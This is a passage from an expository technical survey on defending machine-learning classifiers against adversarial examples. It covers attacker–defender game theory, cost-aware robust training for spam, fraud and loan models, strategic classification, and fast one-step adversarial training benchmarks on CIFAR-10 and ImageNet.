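That loss of accuracy is central to the analysis by Samsinger and colleagues, who treat the problem as a game between two players. The defender, who has to classify a fixed number of inputs, chooses which model to use. The attacker, who controls a fraction *r*_max of the inputs, chooses whether to alter them. Both choose at the same time. The defender earns a reward for each correct answer and incurs a penalty for each wrong one, plus the cost of running the model. In the case they solve in full, the defender has an ordinary model and a hardened one, and the attacker has a single attack.

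Let *O* be the cost of an attempt, *R*₊ the reward for success and *R*₋ the loss from failure. The attack pays if its success rate is above

$$\mu=\frac{O+R_-}{R_++R_-}$$

Samsinger and colleagues expect μ to be close to zero in practice, because altering an input takes little computation and failed attacks are rarely punished. A rational attacker would then attack whenever there was any real chance of success, and hardening would deter nobody. But they count mainly computation as an ongoing cost and assume that hardening doesn't change that cost. If each attempt uses up a $20 card and a success brings in $25, for example, μ is 0.8.

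If the attacker alters a share ρ of all inputs, a model that is right on a share acc of unaltered inputs and a share rob of altered ones is right on (1 − ρ)acc + ρ rob overall. The two models do equally well when

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta\text{acc}}{\Delta\text{acc}+\Delta\text{rob}}$$

where Δacc is the accuracy that hardening loses on unaltered inputs and Δrob is what it gains on altered ones. If *r*_max is no higher than this, Samsinger and colleagues advise against defending. For an image classifier that Mądry and colleagues hardened, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the threshold is about 17%. They consider it realistic that attackers control as little as 1% of inputs.

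Suppose an ordinary model correctly classifies 95% of unaltered inputs and 5% of altered ones, while a hardened model correctly classifies 87% and 45%. The hardened model is more accurate overall when more than 8/(8 + 40), or one sixth, of inputs are altered. If 100 of 1,000 inputs are altered, the ordinary model gets 860 right and the hardened model gets 828. If 200 are altered, the ordinary model gets 770 right and the hardened model gets 786.

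Lighter hardening can be worthwhile even when attackers alter a smaller share of inputs. Samsinger and colleagues also analysed a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each batch of images several times. Reusing each batch twice was the best choice when attackers altered between about 10% and 30% of inputs, and reusing it eight times was best when they altered more.

These thresholds apply only if all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true in security. In one experiment, *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) gives a weight of 200 to missing a sensitive category and 5 to the opposite mistake. The threshold in the round-number example falls from 17% to about 2% if an error on an altered input does ten times as much harm as one on an unaltered input, and rises to 67% if the reverse is true.

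The game has a different outcome when the attack is profitable against the ordinary model but not against the hardened one. Suppose an attempt costs $140, a success brings in $200 and a failure costs nothing more, so the attacker breaks even at a 70% success rate. The attack succeeds 95% of the time against the ordinary model and 55% against the hardened one. If the defender always uses the hardened model, the attacker stops. Once there are no attacks, the ordinary model is the better choice because it is more accurate, but the attacks resume if the defender switches to it.

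In the only equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, both players mix their choices. The defender uses the ordinary model 37.5% of the time, which brings the attack's success rate to exactly 70%. The attacker alters one sixth of all inputs (assuming they control more than that), and the defender classifies 80% of inputs correctly. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter in practice, because any small change in one player's strategy gives the other a reason to abandon the mixture.

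Their assumption that both players choose at the same time also leaves out much of the value of deterrence. A deployed model often stays in use for some time, and attackers can test it before deciding whether to attack. If the defender commits to the hardened model in the example, the attacker stops and the defender gets 87% of inputs right instead of 80%. Commitment can make hardening worthwhile even below the threshold. With an attacker who controls 10% of inputs, the ordinary model gets 86% right under attack, and the hardened model gets 87% right because no attack comes. The defender has to keep using the hardened model after the attacks stop, even though the ordinary one will look better on recent data.

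## Training with the attacker's costs built in

In the min-max objective, the defender chooses *S*, the set of changes the simulated attacker may make. Adversarial training usually sets the same limit for every feature. But a defender who knows that a new email address costs attackers cents and a new payment card about $20 can allow large changes to the address and small ones to the card. The classifier then learns to rely less on features that are cheap to fake, while keeping more of the information in the others than it would with a single limit.

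### Decision trees that allow for cheap changes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, applied this idea to tree ensembles, which are common in malware, phishing and fraud detection. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of splits, each of which checks whether a feature is below some threshold. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees. Training builds each tree one split at a time, trying every feature and threshold and keeping the split that best separates the classes. Trees have no useful gradient, so FGSM and PGD don't work on them.

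The defender first rates the cost of raising each feature's value, and the cost of lowering it, as negligible, low, medium or high. The ratings reflect the price of the change, whether it would make the attack less effective, and whether it would look suspicious. For example, a spammer can remove hashtags from a tweet at almost no cost, but an account that suddenly tweets far more than others is easy to spot. Each rating has its own maximum change, and these limits form a box around each data point. The simulated attacker can move the point anywhere inside its box.

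Suppose six tweets reach the same place in a tree, and the feature is the number of hashtags. The legitimate tweets have 1, 2 and 7 hashtags, and the spam tweets have 8, 11 and 14. The box allows the number to fall by up to 2 or rise by up to 1. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. For two classes it equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of spam, so it is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The gain of a split is the impurity before it minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two resulting groups.

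Ordinary training chooses a threshold of 7.5, which separates the classes perfectly and has a gain of 0.5. However, the legitimate tweet with 7 hashtags could rise to 8, and the spam tweet with 8 could fall to 6. The other four tweets can't cross the threshold. This allows four arrangements, and the gain is lowest when both tweets cross. Each side then has a two-to-one mix with an impurity of 4/9, and the gain is only 0.06.

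No tweet can cross a threshold of 4.5, because the tweet with 2 hashtags can rise only to 3 and the one with 7 can fall only to 5. This split puts two legitimate tweets on one side and one legitimate and three spam tweets on the other, for a gain of 0.25 with or without an attack. Every other threshold has a worst-case gain of 0.1 or less, so robust training produces a threshold of 4.5. This threshold always classifies five of the six tweets correctly. The ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly when nobody attacks, but only four in the worst case.

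With *n* uncertain points there are 2ⁿ arrangements, too many to check for every split. Chen and colleagues take the uncertain points one at a time and put each on whichever side makes the split worse. This finds the worst arrangement in the hashtag example but may miss it in other cases. The method takes very little compute to account for attacks, because it only requires working out which points could cross a threshold, without generating any adversarial examples.

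### The Twitter spam study

Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 423,000 tweets containing links, 44% of them malicious. The 25 features described the account, the tweet and the chain of redirects behind the link. Three of these had a high cost to change in one direction. One of the three was the number of IP addresses hosting the final page, which a spammer can raise only by renting more "bulletproof" servers from hosts that tolerate abuse.

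Chen and colleagues trained 19 models, with boxes of different sizes and proportions, and measured the minimal adversarial cost with a solver. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had shown in 2016 how to write the search for the smallest input change that fools a tree ensemble as a mixed integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Solving it for one example can take up to an hour, which is far too slow for training. For the test, Chen and colleagues made this attack adaptive by setting its feature costs to match the box. In one version, each unit of change costs 1 for a negligible-cost feature, 2 for a low-cost one and 4 for a medium-cost one, and high-cost changes are impossible.

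The table compares some of the models under these costs. The limits are percentages of each feature's maximum value, and for the cost-based models they are listed from negligible-cost to high-cost changes.

| Training | Accuracy | Legitimate tweets flagged | Spam caught if 1% of legitimate tweets are flagged | Average attack cost, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 99.7% | 1 |
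| Uniform limit of 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 81.8% | 8.0 |
| Uniform limit of 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 69.3% | 15.6 |
| Cost-based, 12/6/3/0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 79.5% | 10.6 |
| Cost-based, 9/6/3/3% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 10.4 |
| Cost-based, 32/16/8/0% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 69.1% | 3.4 |

Chen and colleagues report a best result of 10.6 times, from tests in which they priced the attack on each model to match that model's own box. At the prices in the table, another cost-based model reached 10.9 times, but its accuracy was only 94.5%. The model with limits of 9/6/3/3% is probably a better choice than either, because it is almost as expensive to attack and catches much more spam. It also beats the uniform limit of 3% in every column. The uniform limit of 10% produced the highest attack cost, but that model flagged 12% of legitimate tweets. Cost-based limits are therefore useful because they lose less accuracy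 for a given amount of protection.

The comparison is imperfect because the models with uniform limits used an older training algorithm, and the ordinary model had 30 trees while the others had 150 deeper ones. The attack costs are relative, not in dollars. A cost of 10.6 corresponds to moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range, and whether that would deter a spammer depends on what the change costs in practice.

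Widening the box did not reliably add protection. Among the five models whose limits were in the ratio 4:2:1:0, the attack cost rose from 9.9 to 10.6 times the ordinary model's as the largest limit grew from 8% to 12%. It then fell to 3.4 times the ordinary model's as the largest limit grew to 32%. In another group of models the cost fell steadily as the box grew, and in a third it tended to rise.

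One likely reason is that a wide box makes all splits look equally bad. If the hashtag count in the example could fall by 6 or rise by 3, every threshold would have a worst-case gain of zero, and training would have no basis for choosing one. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) trains tree ensembles on examples from a random-search attack with a uniform budget. It similarly recommends training models that are already robust with less than the full budget used in testing.

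Assigning high costs to some features also does little if changing a low-cost one is still enough for evasion. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) reports a median evasion cost of 2 units for every type of model tested on the full set of features. Successful attacks mostly changed the same few low-cost, influential features. Raising costs made a difference only when it blocked these changes, and a set of features chosen to emphasize a site's infrastructure still allowed one of them.

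### Training with a total budget

A box limits each feature separately, so the simulated attacker can change every feature up to its limit at once. A real attacker who spends money on a new card has less left for other changes. Kireev and colleagues therefore train with a limit on the attacker's total cost.

The exact attack is too slow to use in training. It searches through combinations of changes and can take seconds to find one adversarial example. At one second each, altering the roughly 600,000 transactions in the payment-fraud data would take a week, and training goes through the data hundreds of times.

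PGD is fast, but it needs numbers that can change gradually, and a payment can't come partly from an Android phone and partly from an iPhone. Kireev and colleagues get around this by allowing such mixtures during training. They represent a category with one number per option, so that Android is (1, 0) and iPhone is (0, 1), and let the attack use any values in between. The relaxed cost is

$$\bar c(x,x')=\sum_{i}\tfrac{1}{2}k_i\,\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert_1+\sum_{j}\Big(k_j^{-}\,[x_j-x_j']^{+}+k_j^{+}\,[x_j'-x_j]^{+}\Big)$$

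The first sum covers categorical features, where *k*ᵢ is the price of the cheapest change. The second covers numerical features, with separate prices for lowering and raising each one. [*t*]⁺ equals *t* if *t* is positive and zero otherwise. The changes within a given budget form a weighted L1 ball, where the sizes of the changes, multiplied by their prices, add up to no more than the budget.

The relaxed cost is never higher than the real one, so the ball contains every change that a real attacker could afford. It also contains some impossible changes. With a budget of $10, a fraudster can't buy a $20 card, but the simulated attacker can move halfway from one card type to another. A model that resisted everything in the ball would resist all the real attacks too, but it may lose accuracy by defending against payments that could never exist.

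After each gradient step, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point in the ball. This reduces each change by an amount proportional to its price:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\operatorname{sign}(\delta_i)\,\max\big(|\delta_i|-\lambda w_i,\;0\big)$$

Here δᵢ is the proposed change to feature *i*, *w*ᵢ is its price per unit, and λ is the number that brings the total cost down to the budget. Suppose PGD would change one feature by 5 units at $1 each and another by 2 units at $4 each, for a total of $13, and the budget is $6. Then λ is about 0.41. The change to the cheaper feature shrinks to 4.59 units, or 92% of its original size, and the change to the more expensive one shrinks to 0.35 units, or 18%.

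Some costs don't rise in proportion to the change. Kireev and colleagues assume that home-loan applicants can raise their credit score by paying to share the credit of someone with a perfect score. Each payment halves the remaining distance to the maximum, so going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Taking the logarithm of that distance makes each payment a step of the same size, and the method then works as before.

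### Results on bots, payments and loans

Kireev and colleagues compared each hardened model with an undefended model and with one that ignored every feature an attacker could change. Ignoring those features made the second model immune to the attacks they considered.

| Data | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ignoring changeable features | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
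| Payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bot detection, ignoring the features an attacker could change lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A better defence could have improved accuracy very little, so Kireev and colleagues did not train one. Any defender can easily check this before starting adversarial training.

Before adversarial training, an attacker with $10 could get 45% of payments misclassified, averaged over three types of model, and one with $30 could get 57% misclassified. Nearly every attack on the neural network, one of the three types, succeeded. After adversarial training, attackers could make a profit only by spending more than the budget assumed in training. However, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that ignoring the changeable features worked better. This is because changing the device,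 email address and card together costs $20.30, so an attacker with $30 can change all three, and a model that resists every such attack can't use any of them.

### Why equal budgets can backfire

A single budget assumes that attackers will spend as much to steal $20 as to steal $2,000. In a variant for attackers who seek profit, Kireev and colleagues give each example its own budget:

$$\varepsilon(x)=\max\big(g(x)-\tau,\;0\big)$$

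As before, *g*(*x*) is the attacker's gain and τ is the smallest profit they will accept. If τ is $50, the attacker has a budget of $1,950 for altering a $2,000 payment and $150 for altering a $200 payment. They have no budget for a $30 payment, so the model trains on it unaltered. Lowering τ hardens the model more because it increases the attacker's budget in training.

On the loan data, training with τ set at $1 million reduced attack success by 40% without reducing accuracy. Training with equal budgets, by contrast, did little against profit-seeking attackers, and a budget of $4,000 increased the profit they could make from some models.

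A plausible explanation is that $4,000 is very little compared with the value of a loan. Training with that budget teaches the model not to rely on features that are cheap to change, such as the hour of the application or a phone number. The model may then rely more on credit scores, where each payment to improve a score is $10,000. The simulated attacker can't afford that, but it is well worth paying for a fraudster who stands to gain several hundred thousand dollars.

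Kireev and colleagues recommend the profit-based variant when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants. It consistently did better against profit-seeking attackers, and neither method was clearly better against attackers with a fixed budget. This variant assumes that an attack doesn't change the attacker's gain. When fraudsters could also change the payment amount, the hardened models still did better than undefended ones, but stronger hardening no longer reliably improved protection.

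### When the assumed costs are wrong

Both methods need someone to estimate prices. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by calculating an attack's cost automatically from how many features it changes and how far it moves them relative to their normal variation. It also learns rules from the data that exclude impossible combinations, such as a web page whose links are all empty even though a fifth of them lead to other sites. CaFA is a tool for testing models, and its cost measure is easy to apply to new problems. But an automatic measure like this can't capture differences in price, such as a new card costing 200 times as much as disguising a phone.

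If the defender has to guess how much it costs an attacker to change each feature, guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. A lower bound on each cost is enough, because a model that resists attacks at the assumed costs also resists them when the true costs are higher. If the defender overestimates a cost, the model may come to rely on a feature that attackers can change cheaply.

The argument holds only if the model resists the simulated attacker, and lower cost estimates make that harder by enlarging the set of changes it has to withstand. Training can fail at this, as it did for the Twitter models with the widest boxes. Very low estimates can therefore reduce accuracy without adding protection.

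Underestimating costs causes a different problem when honest people also change their inputs. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies decisions such as loan approvals, where good and bad applicants both want to be accepted. Suppose good applicants start with a score of 4 and bad ones with a score of 2, each extra point costs $100, and approval is worth slightly more than $300 to every applicant. Applicants will then pay for up to three points, which lets good applicants reach 7 and bad ones 5, so a pass mark of 6 separates them perfectly.

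A cautious bank that assumes a point costs only $50 expects everyone to gain up to six points. It sets the pass mark at 9, between the 8 it thinks bad applicants can reach and the 10 it expects from good ones. In reality nobody can get above 7, so the bank rejects every applicant. Its low estimate keeps out the bad applicants, as the lower-bound argument implies, but ruins accuracy by keeping out the good ones too. This matters much less in payment fraud, because honest customers don't usually alter their payments to get past a detector.

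Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that if the assumed costs are even slightly wrong, then for some population, a classifier that would be perfect under those costs does no better than chance. This is a worst case, but they also find large losses for a simple bell-shaped population with many features. Errors about the cheapest changes do the most harm. With a budget of $100, an attacker can make 100 changes at $1 each but only 50 at $2 each, whereas a price of $51 instead of $50 makes almost no difference.

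Their remedy is to train against a range of plausible costs:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{c\in C}\;R_c(f)$$

Here *R*_c(*f*) is the error of classifier *f* when people face costs *c*, and *C* is the set of costs that the defender considers possible. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposed an objective of this form. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld then developed efficient training methods with guarantees for linear classifiers. The guarantees still hold if costs change later but stay within *C*. A wider set is more likely to include the true costs, but generally gives a weaker guarantee.

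A classifier can also change the cost of manipulating it. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. The paper's method accounts for next year's costs when choosing this year's classifier. In experiments partly based on admissions data, it was somewhat less accurate in the first year but made fewer errors overall, partly because its choices made later manipulation more expensive. Costs could also shift in security, for example if a detector that favors old accounts encourages people to create accounts now and sell them later.

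### The defender's losses

"Cost-sensitive robustness" concerns the harm an attack does to the defender, not the attacker's costs. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) note that classifying malware as harmless is usually worse than the opposite mistake. They use a matrix in which each entry is the harm done when an attacker gets an input of one class classified as another. Training penalizes the model more for being vulnerable to more harmful errors. The limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel is still the same for every pixel.

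They compared their method with training that treats all errors equally, using handwritten digits. When only changes from 4 to 9 mattered, the share of 4s that the model could not guarantee to protect fell from 10.1% to 1.0%, and the error rate on unaltered digits fell slightly. The benefit was smaller when more kinds of error mattered. When any change to an odd digit counted as harmful, the unprotected share fell from 14.5% to 10.0%.

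A defender could combine the two ideas, using the attacker's costs to choose which changes to simulate and the defender's losses to weight each error. In payment fraud, the two ideas overlap because the fraudster's gain is often the bank's loss. Kireev and colleagues' profit-based training therefore gives the most protection to the payments that would cost the bank most, even though its formula contains only the attacker's gains and costs.

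## Training on examples made in one gradient step

In image recognition, the attacker is usually allowed to change every pixel by up to the same amount. Under this limit, a single gradient is enough to roughly approximate the attacker's best change. Researchers studying low-compute adversarial training have mostly examined how much robustness a defender loses by using this approximation instead of searching for longer.

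### The fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\approx L(\theta,\,x,\,y)+\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i$$

Here *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the *i*th number in the image. Each δᵢ has to stay between −ε and ε, but changing one number uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The sum is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as *g*ᵢ:

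$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) ignores the size of each gradient, because even an input value with very little effect on the loss is worth changing by the full amount allowed.

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attack is usually allowed to change each number by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. Suppose a linear classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 1.5, where anything above zero means "cat", and its weights have an average size of 0.02. Changing one number by 8/255 typically moves the score by about 0.0006. Changing all 3,072 by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 1.93 to −0.43, and the estimated probability of a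 cat falls from 82% to 39%. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with weights of the same average size, the same attack would lower the score by 94.

For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the worst allowed change exactly. In a neural network, the gradient changes with the input, so a large step can move the image past the most harmful point.

### Many small steps

PGD recalculates the gradient after each small step:

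$$\delta^{t+1}=\Pi_S\Big(\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π_S moves the change back to the nearest point in the allowed set *S*. If each pixel can change by at most ε, this means clipping larger changes to that limit. The attack usually starts from a random point in *S*. Testers often restart it several times and count the image as misclassified if any attempt succeeds.

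Suppose an attacker can raise one pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, and raising it by *t* levels gives a loss of 0.5 + 0.2*t* − 0.02*t*². The slope at the original value is 0.2, so the linear approximation predicts a loss of 2.1 after a full step of 8. The actual loss there is 0.82, below the maximum of 1.0 at *t* = 5. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2, 4 and 6, then alternates between 4 and 6 because the slope is positive at 4 and negative at 6. The loss is 0.98 at both points.

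Finding a gradient takes a forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers. Ordinary training needs one of each per update. FGSM training needs two of each, because it has to make the example before learning from it. PGD training with *K* steps needs *K* + 1 of each, so ten steps take eleven pairs of passes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that ten-step training takes about nine times as much compute per update as ordinary training. The figure is below eleven probably because an attack step doesn't need the gradients of the parameters.

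### The first attempts

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did the same on ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs. Their models resisted FGSM but not attacks that took several smaller steps.

Some of the models were also more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, even though the attack is meant to make images harder to classify. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the gradient, so the pattern of changes carries information about the label. A model that always trains on the same simple attack can learn to recognize that pattern instead of the object. The researchers recommended making the examples without using the correct label.

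In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues worked on a related problem, which is that training on FGSM examples can lower the loss without making the model robust. These examples come from the gradient of the model in training, so training can make that gradient a poor guide to harmful changes. The researchers added examples made against other models that had already finished training, which helped against attacks prepared on a different model. They also tried taking a small random step before FGSM, but Wong, Rice and Kolter reported in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) that the resulting models did not withstand a full-strength PGD attack.

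Mądry and colleagues instead trained on PGD examples made in seven steps. Their network correctly classified 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this training took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU).

### Reusing gradients

The backward pass that updates a network's parameters goes through every layer except the input. Extending it to the input gives the gradient with respect to the image with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues developed "free" training, which uses a single backward pass both to update the parameters and to add an FGSM step to the change in the image.

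This alone would give each image only one attack step before training moved to the next batch. Shafahi and colleagues therefore train on each batch *m* times in a row. Each repeat adds a step to the changes already made to the images, and the first step on a new batch starts from the changes left over from the previous batch. They divide the number of passes through the data by *m* to keep the total work the same.

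On CIFAR-10, free training with each batch repeated eight times (*m* = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts was 46.3%, slightly above the 45.5% from PGD training. Repeating each batch only twice lowered robust accuracy to 33.4% but raised accuracy on unaltered images from 86.0% to 91.5%. On ImageNet, free training took two days on four GPUs, whereas earlier adversarial training had used 53 or 128 GPUs.

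### Starting from a random point

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked because its attack steps start from a change left over from an earlier step rather than from the original image. They tested a simpler version, "fast" training, which gives every pixel a random change between −ε and ε, takes one FGSM step and clips the total change to that range.

The preferred step in "Fast is better than free" was 10 levels, with a limit of 8. If the gradient favors raising a pixel, that pixel reaches the limit when its random start is −2 or higher, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise, it ends between 2 and 8. Training therefore covers changes smaller than the limit as well as changes at the limit. FGSM from the original image always moves pixels to the limit, and a network trained that way had a robust accuracy of 0% under PGD. A random start raised this to 44.0% with a step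 of 8 and 46.1% with a step of 10. A step of 16, which takes every pixel to the limit wherever it starts, brought robust accuracy back to 0%. Both zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy suddenly collapses during training.

Fast training took 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, and 12 hours to reach 43% on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 2/255. Free training had taken 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and 50 hours on ImageNet.

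On CIFAR-10, most of that improvement came from lower-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that lets training finish in fewer passes through the data, rather than from the attack. When Wong and colleagues gave the other methods the same advantages, free training and seven-step PGD training each reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so one-step training was nearly three times as fast as free training, rather than a hundred times. On ImageNet, lower-precision arithmetic alone cut free training from 52 hours to 39, and the model from free training was more accurate on unaltered images, at 64.4% compared with 60.9% for the one-step model.

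Wong and colleagues conclude that one-step training can be as effective as PGD training. It does match the 2017 PGD result, but PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, compared with 46.1% in 12 minutes for their best one-step result.

All these figures are upper bounds. To check that one-step training produces real robustness, Wong and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and tested them with an exact solver. The solver proved that 96.8% of images were safe from any attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 after one-step training, and 96.7% after PGD training. The solver was too slow for the CIFAR-10 networks.

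### One-step training in 2026

Researchers have since proposed many other one-step methods, often testing them with different networks, training schedules and amounts of data. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, each method trains a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for 100 passes through the data with no extra images. Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that does best against ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images, and repeat every experiment three times. Their tests include PGD with up to 50 steps and AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning.

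The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy, 50-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Fast (random start) | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Free | 75.2% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 33 min |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 min |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 53.1% | 48.6% | 30 min |
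| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM does much better in Pan and Yao's results than the 0% that Wong and colleagues found, probably because Pan and Yao keep the best version of the network from before any collapse. Under AutoAttack, the best one-step methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training and take about 40% as long to train. NuAT penalizes a network for giving inconsistent answers to slightly different versions of an image. LIET removes information about the label during training, which addresses the weakness that Kurakin and colleagues found. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET.

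The benchmark includes another version of PGD training that scores only 44.3% under AutoAttack, well below the best one-step methods. That version apparently lacks weight averaging, which replaces the network's final parameters with their average over training. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that one-step training has overtaken PGD.

AutoAttack also changes the ranking of methods. LIET beats PGD training by almost two points under the 50-step PGD attack but loses by half a point under AutoAttack. SSAT, which varies the size of the training step, scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under the PGD attack. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces a one-step method that beats some multi-step methods under ten-step PGD with about a tenth of the computation, but two older one-step methods do slightly better than it under AutoAttack.

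Good results on CIFAR-10 don't always carry over to harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.4%, compared with 26.9% for PGD training. LIET reached 26.6%, and on Tiny ImageNet it was level with PGD training at just under 20%. But LIET was less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, at 50.5% compared with 57.6% for PGD training. FGSM-PGI nearly matched PGD training on all three datasets but needed four times as much memory on Tiny ImageNet.

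One-step methods can also be less robust than multi-step methods when the perturbation limit is larger. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, a one-step method with a wider random start, to ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255, N-FGSM reached 22.7% accuracy and PGD training reached 23.8%. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to 0% and PGD training to 4.1%, but a modified one-step method reached 3.5%.

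Some changes that improve one-step methods also improve PGD training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaced the usual training loss with an upper bound on it, which also penalizes the network when an attack changes its outputs. With this loss, the best one-step method reached 48.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while standard PGD training reached 48.3% and took twice as long. But the new loss also raised the accuracy of PGD training to 49.9%.

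Training times don't include the time spent finding good settings. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, point out that several fast methods need separate tuning for each dataset and network, which uses up some of the time they save. Their method keeps the same settings across datasets and networks. Like free training, it reuses gradients that training already computes, in this case to adjust its step size.

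Pan and Yao give every method the same number of passes through the data, so PGD training gets more than twice as much computing time as LIET or NuAT. Wong and colleagues' results are closer to a comparison at equal compute. One-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes, while PGD training took 17 minutes to reach 45%. A defender with very little time to train is therefore probably better off with one step. PGD training did better than one-step training when Wong and colleagues ran it for longer.

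### Much larger training runs

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above any result in the benchmark. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) both rank a network from Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The second entry on RobustBench, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that network. It scores 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a different attack reduces this to 73.1%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 75.0% under AutoAttack with another kind of network.

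The 24-point gap between the leading RobustBench entry and LIET or NuAT is not mainly due to more attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten-step PGD, but they also used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic images. Their training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, by a rough count tens of thousands of times as many as a one-step run in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of synthetic images separately, using a smaller network and ten attack steps in every case. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9% with training only on the original photographs, and 73.8% when nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic.

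Larger runs also lose less accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 93.0% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so LIET is about 12 points less accurate. The leading network on RobustBench scores 93.7%, about 6 points below the best ordinary classifier of any kind. If ordinary models get every altered image wrong, the formula from Samsinger and colleagues implies that LIET is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than about 20% of inputs. The threshold for the RobustBench network is about 7%.

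Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further this approach could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted formulas for the loss. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, one of these formulas would be

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results (α is no longer a step size). A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but *E* stays the same. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

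Part of the remaining 10% may be impossible for anyone to classify. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.5%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the object in their label, and that some clearly showed a different one. Excluding those 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the result suggests that a limit of 8/255 is too high for some pictures.

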